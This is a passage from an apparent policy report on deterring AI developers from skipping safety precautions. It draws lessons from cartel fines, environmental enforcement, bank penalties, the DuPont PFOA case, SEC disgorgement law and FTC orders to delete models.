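Researchers disagree about whether double liability helped in a crisis. Richard Grossman found in a 2001 article, using state-level data, that it reduced risk-taking in calm periods but not during widespread financial distress. Felipe Aldunate and three colleagues later compared about 4,200 similar-sized banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability became distressed 29% more often than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. The later study has the better comparison because it compares individual banks with others nearby, not whole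 states. It still suggests only a moderate benefit, because many banks failed under both rules.

### What carries over to AI developers

The thin subsidiary is the easiest of these arrangements to imagine at an AI company. The $5 billion precaution in the earlier example would save the developer's owners $3.2 billion a year. If the developer put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with $10 billion in assets, and courts respected the separation, the precaution would save the owners only $80 million a year. The developer would then also skip a $1 billion precaution that it might otherwise have taken.

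Courts might not respect the separation. An AI subsidiary would probably need its parent's engineers, data centres and trained models, and a parent that runs the dangerous operation itself can be liable even under the *Bestfoods* rule. A chemical plant is easier to separate because it has its own site and staff. The arrangement would work better for a developer that licensed its model to a small independent company and let that company run the riskiest applications.

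California's SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a "large" developer, so a company cannot escape the duties by dividing its sales among affiliates. But this only determines who has to follow the rules. To prevent thinly capitalized subsidiaries, a legislature would also have to make the parent liable for what its affiliates do.

Bonds could deter small developers that fines cannot. In the earlier example, it took a $7.2 billion fine to enforce the $5 billion precaution, and a company with $1 billion could not pay it. A state could instead require a bond before training begins and keep the money if the company skipped the precaution. A small company would have to persuade a bond provider that it would comply. The state would still have to discover the breach, since a bond only solves the problem of collecting the money.

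A bond works best when it guarantees a definite task. Every oil well eventually needs plugging, and the cost is fairly predictable. Securing a model's weights, completing a set of tests and withdrawing a model on request are similar tasks. Paying for a catastrophe is different because a bond for it would have the same limits as insurance. The Texas results therefore support bonds for specific safety duties much more than they support a bond for all possible harm.

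The effect on the market could also be worse than in Texas, where thousands of operators remained and the larger ones had better environmental records. A large bond for frontier training might leave only a few companies, and there is no comparable evidence that the largest AI developers are the safest.

The results on personal exposure apply to AI executives, except that a skipped safety test may never come to light. A bank failure is public, so a New England banker could expect creditors to come after him. The executive in the earlier example was still $20 million ahead after the equity fine. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, deterring that executive would mean putting $80 million of other personal wealth at risk, and many executives do not have that much. Those who do could move assets to a spouse or a trust, which would have the same effect as the New England marriage laws.

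Pay could make this worse. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies where executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile. Stock options have this effect, because their holder gains from a large rise and loses nothing more after a large fall. An AI start-up that pays its leaders largely in options gives them a similar reason to gamble. (The section "Cases of executive liability" covers modern rules on recovering pay and punishing managers.)

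Researchers could measure all these effects because the harms were common. The toxic release data contain about half a million records, and hundreds of banks and thousands of oil wells fail in a bad period. Researchers would have almost no AI catastrophes to count. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing one each year, there would be a 37% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. A liability rule that cut each developer's annual chance to 0.2% would raise that to 82%. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had worked, even though it had cut the risk by four-fifths.

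A study of AI developers would have to measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did with equipment changes at chemical plants. It could count completed safety tests, spending on security or the time between finding a problem and fixing it. Finding a comparison group would be harder, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so California's law can also change its conduct in Texas. The clearest remaining comparison is between developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only a handful of them.

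## The record of fines in antitrust, environmental and bank enforcement

Antitrust authorities, environmental agencies and bank regulators have fined large companies for decades, sometimes billions of dollars. These regulators have records only of the breaches that somebody discovered, whereas the laboratory experimenters saw every breach.

### How the United States and the EU fine cartels

Both systems start from a company's sales of the product whose price it fixed. American sentencing guidelines set a base fine of 20% of those sales over the life of the cartel. The court then multiplies the base fine by 0.75 to 4, depending on how blameworthy the company was. A company that sold $200 million of the product a year for five years would face a base fine of $200 million and a final fine of $150 million to $800 million.

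The 20% figure is based on the assumption that cartels raise prices by about 10%. The American Antitrust Institute (2013) traced that assumption to an estimate by Douglas Ginsburg, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, and knew of no other estimate that the commission drafting the guidelines had received.

To set a cartel fine, the European Commission multiplies up to 30% of a company's sales in one year by the number of years the cartel lasted. It then adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of a year's sales, however short the cartel was, as *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* explains. If the Commission used 20% for both parts, a company with €200 million in yearly sales would owe €240 million for a five-year cartel.

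The fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. A conglomerate with €10 billion in turnover would pay the full €240 million. A company that sold only the cartel's product would have a turnover of €200 million and pay at most €20 million. If the cartel had raised prices by 20% without losing customers, that company would have gained about €167 million over the five years. The cap would save the company from bankruptcy but leave it with most of its illegal profit.

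The European Commission fairly often reduces cartel fines because of the legal cap. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission’s Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* counts 54 firms whose fines were reduced for this reason, and ten whose fines were reduced because they could not pay. Specialised AI start-ups resemble single-product companies, since nearly all their revenue comes from their models, and the EU AI Act's 3% cap is lower than the cap on cartel fines.

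### Overcharges and detection rates

To judge whether such fines deter cartels, economists need to know how much cartels gain and how often authorities catch them. Both are hard to measure. Researchers can't observe the price customers would have paid without the cartel, so they infer it, for example from prices before the cartel began.

Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, report a median overcharge of 23% across 1,705 estimates, some for cartels as old as the eighteenth century. The mean is about 49%, because a few cartels raised prices enormously. Both are well above the 10% overcharge used to set the American guidelines. But Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni argued that the published estimates are too high, partly because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. After correcting for this and for errors in the underlying models, they put the median at about 14%.

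Connor and Lande report that many sources put the chance of detecting a secret cartel at between 10% and 30%. A much-cited 1991 article by Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard puts the chance of detection in a single year at 13% to 17% at most. A cartel with a 15% chance of being caught each year has a 62% chance of being caught within six years, so confusing the annual chance with the chance over a cartel's lifetime can change the estimate a great deal.

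Bryant and Eckard's figure also covers only cartels that the authorities caught. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing* points out that a reliable rate for all cartels would require information about the undiscovered ones. If most cartels are never caught, the true yearly chance of being caught is well below 15%.

### Whether cartels still pay

Connor and Lande used the multiplier approach described earlier, calculating an optimal sanction by dividing the harm by the chance of detection and conviction. They compared it with the total that 75 cartels had paid in the United States, counting company fines, fines on individuals, private settlements and a money value for prison time. In results first published in 2012, the total was between 9% and 21% of the optimal amount. Seventy-three of the 75 cartels paid less than the optimal amount, and about half paid less than a tenth of it.

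With a detection rate of 25%, the optimal sanction is about four times the harm. A sanction worth 21% of that is only about 84% of the harm, so most of these cartels made money even though they were caught. American cartel victims can sue for three times their losses, but in 71 cases the median settlement was 37% of the loss.

These calculations leave out legal costs and damage to a company's reputation, which Connor and Lande believed were usually small. They also assume that the overcharge estimates are about right. If the typical overcharge were 14% rather than 23%, the sanctions would look considerably closer to the optimal level, but even doubling them from 21% of that level would leave them below half of it.

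Researchers disagree more about European fines. *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (Monnier and Combe, 2011) compared the fines in 64 EU decisions from 1975 to 2009 with the companies' illegal gains, and judged the fines moderate whatever the probability of detection. Only one of the 64 reached the paper's deterrent level. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015) examined 121 fines on individual companies from 2005 to 2010 and concluded that roughly 30% to 80% were large enough to deter.

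The two teams differ mainly in how they treat time. Suppose a company gains €10 million a year from a six-year cartel and has a 15% chance of being caught each year. Monnier and Combe divide the total gain of €60 million by 15%, which gives a deterrent fine of €400 million. Allain and colleagues assume the company decides each year whether to continue. Another year brings €10 million and a 15% chance of the fine, so any fine above €67 million makes it quit. A fine of €100 million would therefore be more than enough by Allain and colleagues' method, though far below what Monnier and Combe's requires.

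The €400 million figure is too high because it compares six years of gains with the chance of being caught in a single year. Using the 62% chance of being caught within six years would give €96 million. The €67 million figure may be too low because it is based on the assumption that a company that quits can no longer be fined for the earlier years. The Commission can still fine a cartel for several years after it ends, so quitting removes less of the risk than assumed.

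The teams also used different overcharges and different periods. Monnier and Combe relied partly on Connor's estimates of 20% for domestic cartels and 30% for international ones, and most of their decisions came before the Commission raised its fines. Allain and colleagues tested a range of overcharges, and their answer depends heavily on which one is right:

| Overcharge | Fines that deter if customers buy as much as before | Fines that deter if customers cut back sharply |
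|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 87% |
| 13% | 52% | 67% |
| 20% | 40% | 51% |
| 30% | 30% | 44% |

The table assumes a 15% yearly chance of detection. If the true chance is lower, fewer of the fines were large enough to deter. Allain and colleagues mostly used fines before any leniency reductions, so many companies paid less than the amounts tested. However, they also left out private damages, which add to what companies pay. European fines seem to have risen a long way towards a deterrent level after 2005, with perhaps half reaching it and the rest falling short by very different amounts.

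For AI developers, the disagreement about time matters more than the one about prices. A developer that skips a test before a release makes a single, irreversible decision, so the fine has to outweigh the whole gain. In the earlier example, that took a fine of $32 billion. A developer that fails to monitor its models for misuse can start at any time. If it saved $2 billion a year by not monitoring and had a 25% chance of being caught each year, a fine of $8 billion would give it a reason to start now, provided that starting ended its liability. An amnesty for developers that correct a continuing breach could therefore make a moderate fine more effective.

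### The dispute over repeat offenders

Another test of fines is whether punished companies break the law again. In 2010, Connor wrote that cartel recidivism was common and appeared to be "increasing rapidly". Three Justice Department officials rejected this in *Recidivism Eliminated* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011). According to the law firm Hausfeld's *99 antitrust problems is recidivism one*, the department said there had been "not even a single instance of cartel recidivism within the United States" between 1999 and 2009.

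Connor counted companies that took part in several cartels, while the officials counted only companies that joined a cartel after a conviction for an earlier one. The choice of definition makes a large difference in the European figures for 2010 to 2019. Of the 272 companies that the Commission prosecuted, 46, or 17%, had taken part in more than one cartel, and together they accounted for 167 infringements. Only seven, or 2.6%, were repeat offenders by the Commission's count, and just two of those had a prior conviction.

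The narrow definition of recidivism is the right one for judging whether a fine changed the behaviour of the company that paid it. American enforcement has done well by that test. PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026) reports that there still appears to have been no such case since 1999. This record cannot be credited to fines alone, because the United States also began sending more cartel managers to prison in those years. Convicted companies might also have become better at hiding their offences.

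The broad definition is more useful for asking whether the threat of a fine deterred companies, since a company that joined three or four cartels before anyone caught it was evidently not deterred. According to Connor, European officials treat repeat offending as a serious problem and increase fines for it, while American officials dismiss it as unimportant.

New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for later violations of their AI laws. The effect depends on what counts as a later violation. If a developer cut short the tests for four models before anyone noticed, a prosecutor would want to treat the last three as later violations, while the developer would argue that none were, because it had never been penalised before.

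### Fines on large technology companies

Cartel fines are one-off payments for past conduct. The Dutch competition authority instead tried a penalty that grew each week against Apple, which required dating apps in its App Store to use Apple's payment system. It ordered Apple to allow other systems by mid-January 2022 or pay €5 million a week, up to €50 million. Apple's revenue that year was about $394 billion, so it took in €5 million in less than eight minutes.

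Apple proposed changes that the authority found inadequate, and it incurred the penalty every week for ten weeks, until the total reached the ceiling. The European competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said that Apple seemed to prefer paying the fines to complying. In May the authority announced it was preparing a new order with further penalties, and in June it accepted a revised offer. Dating apps could now use other payment systems, but Apple still charged them a 27% commission, down from 30%. Since an app also had to pay its new payment provider, it saved little or nothing by switching.

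Dutch dating apps bring Apple very little money, so it was probably defending its rules in the rest of the world. A regulator that bases a penalty on the size of the local market will underestimate the company's gain in such a case. American states could make the same mistake with a developer that sells one model worldwide. Because the penalty had a ceiling, Apple also knew in advance the most that its delay could cost.

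In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking an earlier promise about its users' privacy. This was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and far more than any company had previously paid over privacy. Its share price rose when newspapers reported the figure. But Facebook had warned investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that the case was ending, so the rise does not prove the fine was too small.

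The settlement also made Facebook review the privacy risks of new products, create an independent privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. The company, now called Meta, says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, which would make these duties more expensive than the fine. But the settlement did not limit how much data Facebook could collect or how it could use that data for advertising, which was the main objection of the two FTC commissioners who voted against it. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new terms too, which the company denied.

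The EU's recent fines have been smaller in proportion to company revenue. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Each fine was about 0.14% of the company's yearly revenue, although the Act allows up to 10%. In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, about 1% of its parent company's yearly revenue, for favouring its own advertising services.

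Apple had forbidden app developers to tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In June 2025, on the last day before daily penalties could begin, it relaxed the rule and introduced a new set of fees. The penalties could have reached 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $54 million a day, roughly ten times what the Dutch authority had charged per week. The timing suggests that the threat of daily penalties influenced Apple more than the €500 million fine did. Meta had made users choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. It agreed to offer them a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The Commission had suggested that Google might need to sell part of its advertising business, but Google offered only to change some of its practices.

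In all these cases the companies changed specific practices but kept the source of the profit where they could. Apple still collects a commission and Meta still sells targeted advertising. An AI developer might likewise respond to a fine by adding a test or a committee while releasing its models on the same schedule, so a regulator that wants to delay a release has to order the delay.

### Paper mills and escalating penalties

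Much smaller fines have worked well against water pollution. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced violations of discharge limits across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

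Shimshack and Ward explained this by the regulator's reputation. Mill managers do not know exactly how strict the state agency is, and they learn more about this when it fines a neighbouring mill. A study that looked only at the fined mill would miss most of the benefit. Regulators may also impose more fines after an unusually bad year, when violations would have fallen anyway, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

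Small fines were enough partly because the mills have to measure their discharges and report them regularly, so the agency can see most violations. Many violations are also cheap to prevent, for example by maintaining the treatment equipment properly. Some duties in the AI laws are similar, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time. There are so few developers that all of them would soon hear if one was fined for a late report. Such a fine would do much less to discourage a developer from cutting short a test that outsiders can't see, when doing so is worth billions.

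Air pollution enforcement relies more on escalation. The EPA can classify a plant with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and much larger fines until the plant fixes its problems. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) modeled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system, and fitted the model to enforcement records. They estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if fines stayed the same in total but no longer depended on each plant's history.

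Escalation works in the model because compliance costs differ across plants. Most plants fix problems early to stay off the high-priority list and pay little, so the regulator can reserve heavy fines for the few that hold out. A uniform fine that raised the same amount would be too high for minor violations and too low for persistent ones. The 164% is a model prediction, not an observed change, so it is less certain than the result for paper mills, but it supports the earlier argument for marginal deterrence.

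An AI regulator would have less time to escalate penalties. A plant can pollute slightly for years while the EPA watches its record, but a developer may release only a few major models a year, and its first serious breach could be catastrophic. Escalation is better suited to lesser failures, such as incomplete audit logs or slow incident reports. Tripling a $1 million maximum penalty is also very weak escalation for a company of Anthropic's size.

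### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

Researchers rarely see how a company weighs a future penalty. Lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont produced thousands of internal documents, which *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses to reconstruct a 1984 decision.

DuPont made Teflon with a chemical called PFOA, which it had released from a plant in West Virginia since 1951. By 1984 its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. Two of seven babies born to workers exposed to it had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. That year, employees quietly collected local tap water and found PFOA in it. Executives met in May to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or keep using and releasing it. They chose the last and later more than doubled production.

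Shapira and Zingales first estimated what PFOA was worth to DuPont. Managers had said that replacing it would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. Over the product's remaining life, that profit was worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, so stopping altogether would have been very expensive.

Burning the waste would have been cheap by comparison. An internal memo estimated that an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales valued these costs at $18.8 million in total, which implies running the incinerator for ever. Running it only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, would have cost about $15 million.

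They then estimated the harm, counting only the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and only six diseases that a scientific panel had linked to PFOA, and leaving out all environmental damage. The harm still came to $369 million, about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so burning the waste was clearly the best choice for society.

For DuPont's shareholders, the harm mattered only if the company had to pay for it. The known payments up to 2017 came to more than $1.1 billion, but they came so late that they were worth little in 1984. Shapira and Zingales discounted them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time. The last column applies that rate to each payment:

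| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Settlement with local residents | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | About $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the EPA | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of 3,500 lawsuits | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |

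The total is about $100 million, so spending $18.8 million to avoid it was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was above 19%. Below that, a manager who cared only about shareholders would keep polluting, even if he knew the exact penalties in advance.

No document records what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%. In 1991, the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had not disclosed, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years together. The case against DuPont also depended on several unlikely events. A farmer whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising a court could obtain them. A West Virginia court had just allowed people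 to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers then spent settlement money on a very large health study, which made the later claims possible. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

The 50% is only an illustration, and DuPont might still have paid something without some of these events, so the possible outcomes were not limited to the full penalty or none. Shapira and Zingales also left out damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the 19%. The rate on ten-year government debt was 13.5%, which is arguably a better match for payments due decades later. Using that rate for both the payments and the incinerator would raise the break-even chance to about 27%. Their conclusion that polluting could have been profitable is therefore fairly robust, although one case cannot show how common such decisions are. They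 chose DuPont partly because it had an excellent reputation and seemed an unlikely offender.

The penalty failed mainly because DuPont controlled the information. In 1991 its executives declined to fund further research into PFOA and decided to "do the study after we are sued". When tests found PFOA in local water above the company's own limit of one part per billion, it raised the limit to 150. Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on rewarding whistleblowers and shortening delays than on larger penalties, which could give companies more reason to hide what they know.

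A frontier developer has a similar advantage, since it runs most of the tests on its own models and writes the framework it must follow. Like DuPont, it could relax a threshold that it was about to exceed, in this case with a new model. California's law requires a developer to publish and explain any material change to its framework, so outsiders would at least see the new threshold, but they would not see a study the developer had decided not to run.

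The delay would probably be shorter than 33 years, because a cyberattack causes damage at once, while cancer can take decades to appear. But investigations are slow even when the harm is plain. From 2017 to 2019, the European Commission took an average of 5.5 years to complete a cartel case, long enough for a developer to replace its models several times.

### Penalties on banks

Banks have paid more in penalties than any other industry. The Boston Consulting Group counted about $321 billion worldwide from the 2008 financial crisis to the end of 2016. The largest penalties were for selling bad mortgage investments before the crisis, such as the $16.65 billion that Bank of America agreed to in 2014, although $7 billion of that was relief for borrowers rather than cash.

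The total does not show whether the penalties deterred anyone, because it could be high either if regulators were strict or if banks broke the law constantly. The histories of individual banks are more informative. In 2012 the Swiss bank UBS paid $1.5 billion for manipulating Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the parent bank. In 2015 the department cancelled that agreement because UBS traders had also misbehaved in the currency markets. UBS pleaded guilty and paid another $203 million.

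Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade tax and paid $2.6 billion. In May 2025 one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to doing so again and agreed to pay about $511 million. UBS had bought Credit Suisse in 2023, so UBS's shareholders bore the cost of the second case. Regulators eventually capped the growth of Wells Fargo, another frequent offender (see "Cases of licence revocation, growth caps and debarment").

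In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with it before. This figure, which covers all industries, can be much higher than the share of punished companies that offend again, though it is often quoted as evidence that fines do not work. Suppose 1,000 companies have settled in the past, and 15 of this year's 100 settlements are with companies from that group. Then 15% of the settlements involve repeat offenders, but only 1.5% of the companies punished earlier have reoffended and been caught this year.

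Size also makes repeat offences more likely. A bank with 200,000 employees in dozens of countries has far more chances to break the law than a small manufacturer, and two cases may involve unrelated divisions. Regulators watch a bank more closely after its first offence, so they discover more. A second case is therefore not always proof that the first fine failed. These explanations are less convincing for Credit Suisse, whose second offence was so similar to its first.

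Frontier developers have only a few thousand employees, and a handful of executives decide when to release a model. A developer that skipped a test for a second time would therefore find it harder to blame a distant division than a bank would after a second trading scandal. This makes a repeat offence by a developer stronger evidence that the first penalty was too small.

The surest remedy for the Libor scandal was replacing the rate, not fining the banks. Banks had set Libor by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs, and a trader could persuade a colleague to skew those estimates. Regulators replaced it with rates based on actual transactions, and most of the old dollar rates ended in 2023. Traders can no longer manipulate the rate in the same way, even if a fine would not deter them.

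### The breaches nobody found

EU cartel fines rose from €293 million in 1995–1999 to €9.4 billion in 2005–2009, according to Allain and colleagues. Companies may have formed more cartels, or the Commission may have caught more of them or fined each one more. The number of fines is just as ambiguous. If there are 100 breaches a year and a regulator finds 10% of them, it imposes ten fines. If better enforcement cuts breaches to 50 and the regulator finds 30% of them, it imposes 15 fines, even though there are half as many breaches.

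Detected breaches may also be unrepresentative. In about half of the EU cartels prosecuted between 2010 and 2019, the companies seem to have stopped colluding before one of them confessed, so the Commission was often learning about cartels that had already failed. Stable and profitable cartels, whose members have no reason to confess, may be missing from the estimates of both overcharges and detection.

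Evidence that fines work is most convincing where the regulator sees almost every breach. The paper mills reported their own discharges, so a fall in recorded violations probably meant that pollution fell, though a mill could still falsify its reports. Regulators have no such record of secret cartels or of what chemical companies knew about their products, so a similar fall there could mean that companies had learned to hide violations better.

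Regulators can partly solve this problem with random checks. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion its ordinary audits miss. An AI regulator could choose releases at random and examine the complete test logs. Suppose developers made 20 major releases in a year, and full checks of five found one release whose developer had cut its tests short. The best guess would be that four of the 20 releases involved such a breach. If complaints and whistleblowers had revealed only one of the four, the ordinary detection rate would be about 25%. The estimate would be very rough with such small numbers, but it would improve each year and give legislators some evidence about the probability of detection, which they need to set the size of the fine.

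## Cases of disgorgement and model deletion

A court can order *disgorgement*, which makes a company give up the profit it made from a breach. Legislators then do not have to guess how large a fine must be to exceed the gain, because the court measures the gain afterwards. American regulators have extended the idea to AI by making companies delete models they built through unlawful conduct.

### Taking back the profit

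The court starts with the revenue the breach caused and subtracts the legitimate expenses of earning it. The hypothetical developer gained $8 billion by skipping its 60-day test. Suppose in those 60 days the untested model brought in $4 billion of extra revenue and cost $2.5 billion to run and sell, for a profit of $1.5 billion. A court that counted only the 60 days would miss the other $6.5 billion, which comes in later years from customers who chose the model because it was first and then stayed.

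Which expenses the court deducts matters as much. If the developer spent $2 billion training the model, it would have spent that money whether or not it ran the test, so the court should not deduct it. If the court did, the developer would show a loss for the 60 days and have nothing to disgorge. AI companies that report operating losses have an obvious reason to argue for this deduction.

Even a court that measured the gain perfectly would not deter the developer. With a 25% chance of a sanction, it expects to hand back $2 billion on average and keep $6 billion. In general it keeps (1 − p) × g, which is above zero unless detection is certain. Deterrence requires a penalty on top, and the amount depends on the probability of a sanction:

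| Probability of a sanction | Expected gain left after disgorgement | Extra penalty needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 25% | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| 10% | $7.2 billion | $72 billion |

Disgorgement therefore provides most of the deterrence needed against a breach that is hard to hide, such as releasing a model that a regulator has ordered off the market. If the company secretly cut a test short, however, disgorgement would replace only a quarter of the $32 billion break-even fine.

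Delayed repayment leaves the developer with a profit even if it is certain to be caught. Suppose it pays back the $8 billion after five years with 7% annual interest, a total of $11.2 billion. At the 15% discount rate used earlier, that payment has a present value of only $5.6 billion, so the developer has in effect borrowed the money cheaply and is $2.4 billion ahead.

### From Kokesh to Sripetch

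Most American law on disgorgement comes from cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. For decades the SEC asked courts for disgorgement even though no statute mentioned it by name. The Supreme Court then began to limit this remedy.

In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement counted as a penalty under the five-year time limit. A lower court had ordered an investment adviser to give up $34.9 million, but $29.9 million of that came from conduct more than five years before the SEC sued, so the SEC was too late to recover it.

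*Liu v. SEC* (2020) concerned a couple who had raised nearly $27 million for a cancer treatment centre they never built. The Court allowed disgorgement as an equitable remedy, meaning one that restores a fair position and does not punish. According to Mondaq's summary, the SEC could take only net profits, and the award had to be for victims. Courts could still refuse to deduct expenses that merely kept a fraud going.

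Congress responded within months with a law that took effect in January 2021. It added disgorgement to the SEC's listed remedies and extended the time limit for seeking it to ten years for deliberate violations, but left unclear whether the limits in *Liu* still applied.

The Court answered part of that question on 4 June 2026 in *Sripetch v. SEC*. Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had taken part in schemes to talk up the price of cheap shares and then sell them, argued that the SEC had to prove investors had lost money. The Court unanimously disagreed, because disgorgement concerns what the wrongdoer gained, as Campbell, Nowak and colleagues explain in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*.

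That is the most useful part of the ruling for penalizing AI developers. A developer may earn billions by skipping a safety test without hurting anybody, so if disgorgement required proof of loss, it would be useless until an accident happened.

But Sripetch had conceded that his schemes violated investors' legal rights, so, as Campbell and colleagues point out, the ruling does not settle whether disgorgement is available for technical breaches that invade nobody's protected interests. A developer's lawyers would argue that skipping a test is such a breach. They would also ask who the victims are and how the money could go to them. A Florida broker-dealer has already asked the Court to take up the question of identifying victims, according to Law360's *Justices Asked To Again Tackle SEC Disgorgement*.

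A court probably cannot fix the detection problem by multiplying disgorgement by four. According to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, warned that using the new provision "to secure penalties" would go beyond what *Liu* allowed. He cited *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the 2024 decision giving defendants the right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud. Justice Clarence Thomas would also require a jury for disgorgement.

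A legislature that wanted to take more than the gain could avoid much of this dispute by authorising a penalty of several times the gain and accepting that juries would decide some cases. Enforcement would be somewhat slower, but the law would no longer rely on classifying a punishment as something else.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less power to recover money than the SEC. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on allowed only injunctions. The FTC can still obtain money when a company breaks certain rules or an earlier order, but it lost its quickest way to do so in a first case of deception. Congress gave the SEC express power to seek disgorgement soon after *Liu*, but it has not restored the FTC's power.

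### What the SEC orders and what it collects

The sums that courts and the SEC order are large and erratic. These are the totals for recent fiscal years, which end in September, from a table on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance:

| Fiscal year | Disgorgement ordered | Penalties ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
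| 2023 | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | $6.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2025 | $10.8 billion | $7.2 billion |

The 2025 figure is mostly a result of timing. It includes judgments in the long-running litigation over Robert Allen Stanford's $8 billion Ponzi scheme, and amounts that the SEC treated as already paid through other cases, such as criminal ones. Without these, the SEC (2026) reports that disgorgement orders totaled $1.4 billion. The agency returned about $262 million to investors that year.

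The SEC collects much less than it orders. It collected 55% of the $20 billion ordered over the five fiscal years to September 2018, according to Wall Street Journal figures in the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *WSJ* (2019). Slashdot's *SEC Writes Off $10 Billion in Fines It Can't Collect*, which also summarises the Journal, gives 23% for fiscal 2024. The amount ordered that year included a $4.4 billion judgment against Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company. If Terraform paid nothing, the SEC collected about half of the rest.

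At the end of September 2024, people and companies owed the SEC $2.09 billion in disgorgement and penalties, and the agency expected never to collect $1.58 billion of that, according to financial statements audited by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The figures exclude money owed to courts and receivers.

None of these rates is a good measure of how well disgorgement works. An older GAO report found that the SEC had collected only 14% of the disgorgement ordered from 1995 to 2001, but also that the data were unreliable and a few huge orders dominated the result. Many defendants are fraudsters who have spent the money. A frontier developer with $40 billion in cash could pay back $8 billion, so collection would be a serious problem only if the company had failed. Proving how much the company gained would be harder than collecting the money.

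### Orders to delete a model

Model deletion is sometimes called algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it built and not only the money it earned. The reasoning is that a model trained on unlawfully obtained data still benefits from that data after it is deleted, so deleting only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained.

The FTC first applied this remedy to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the FTC called this a "novel remedy".

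A later order was against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. Another was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in its shops that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

| Company | Year | What it had to delete | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
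| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms that came from it | No further false statements about privacy |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' photos | Express consent before using facial recognition |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | Children's data collected unlawfully, and algorithms built from it | $1.5 million penalty |
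| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face images and the models built from them, with instructions to outside firms to do the same | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |

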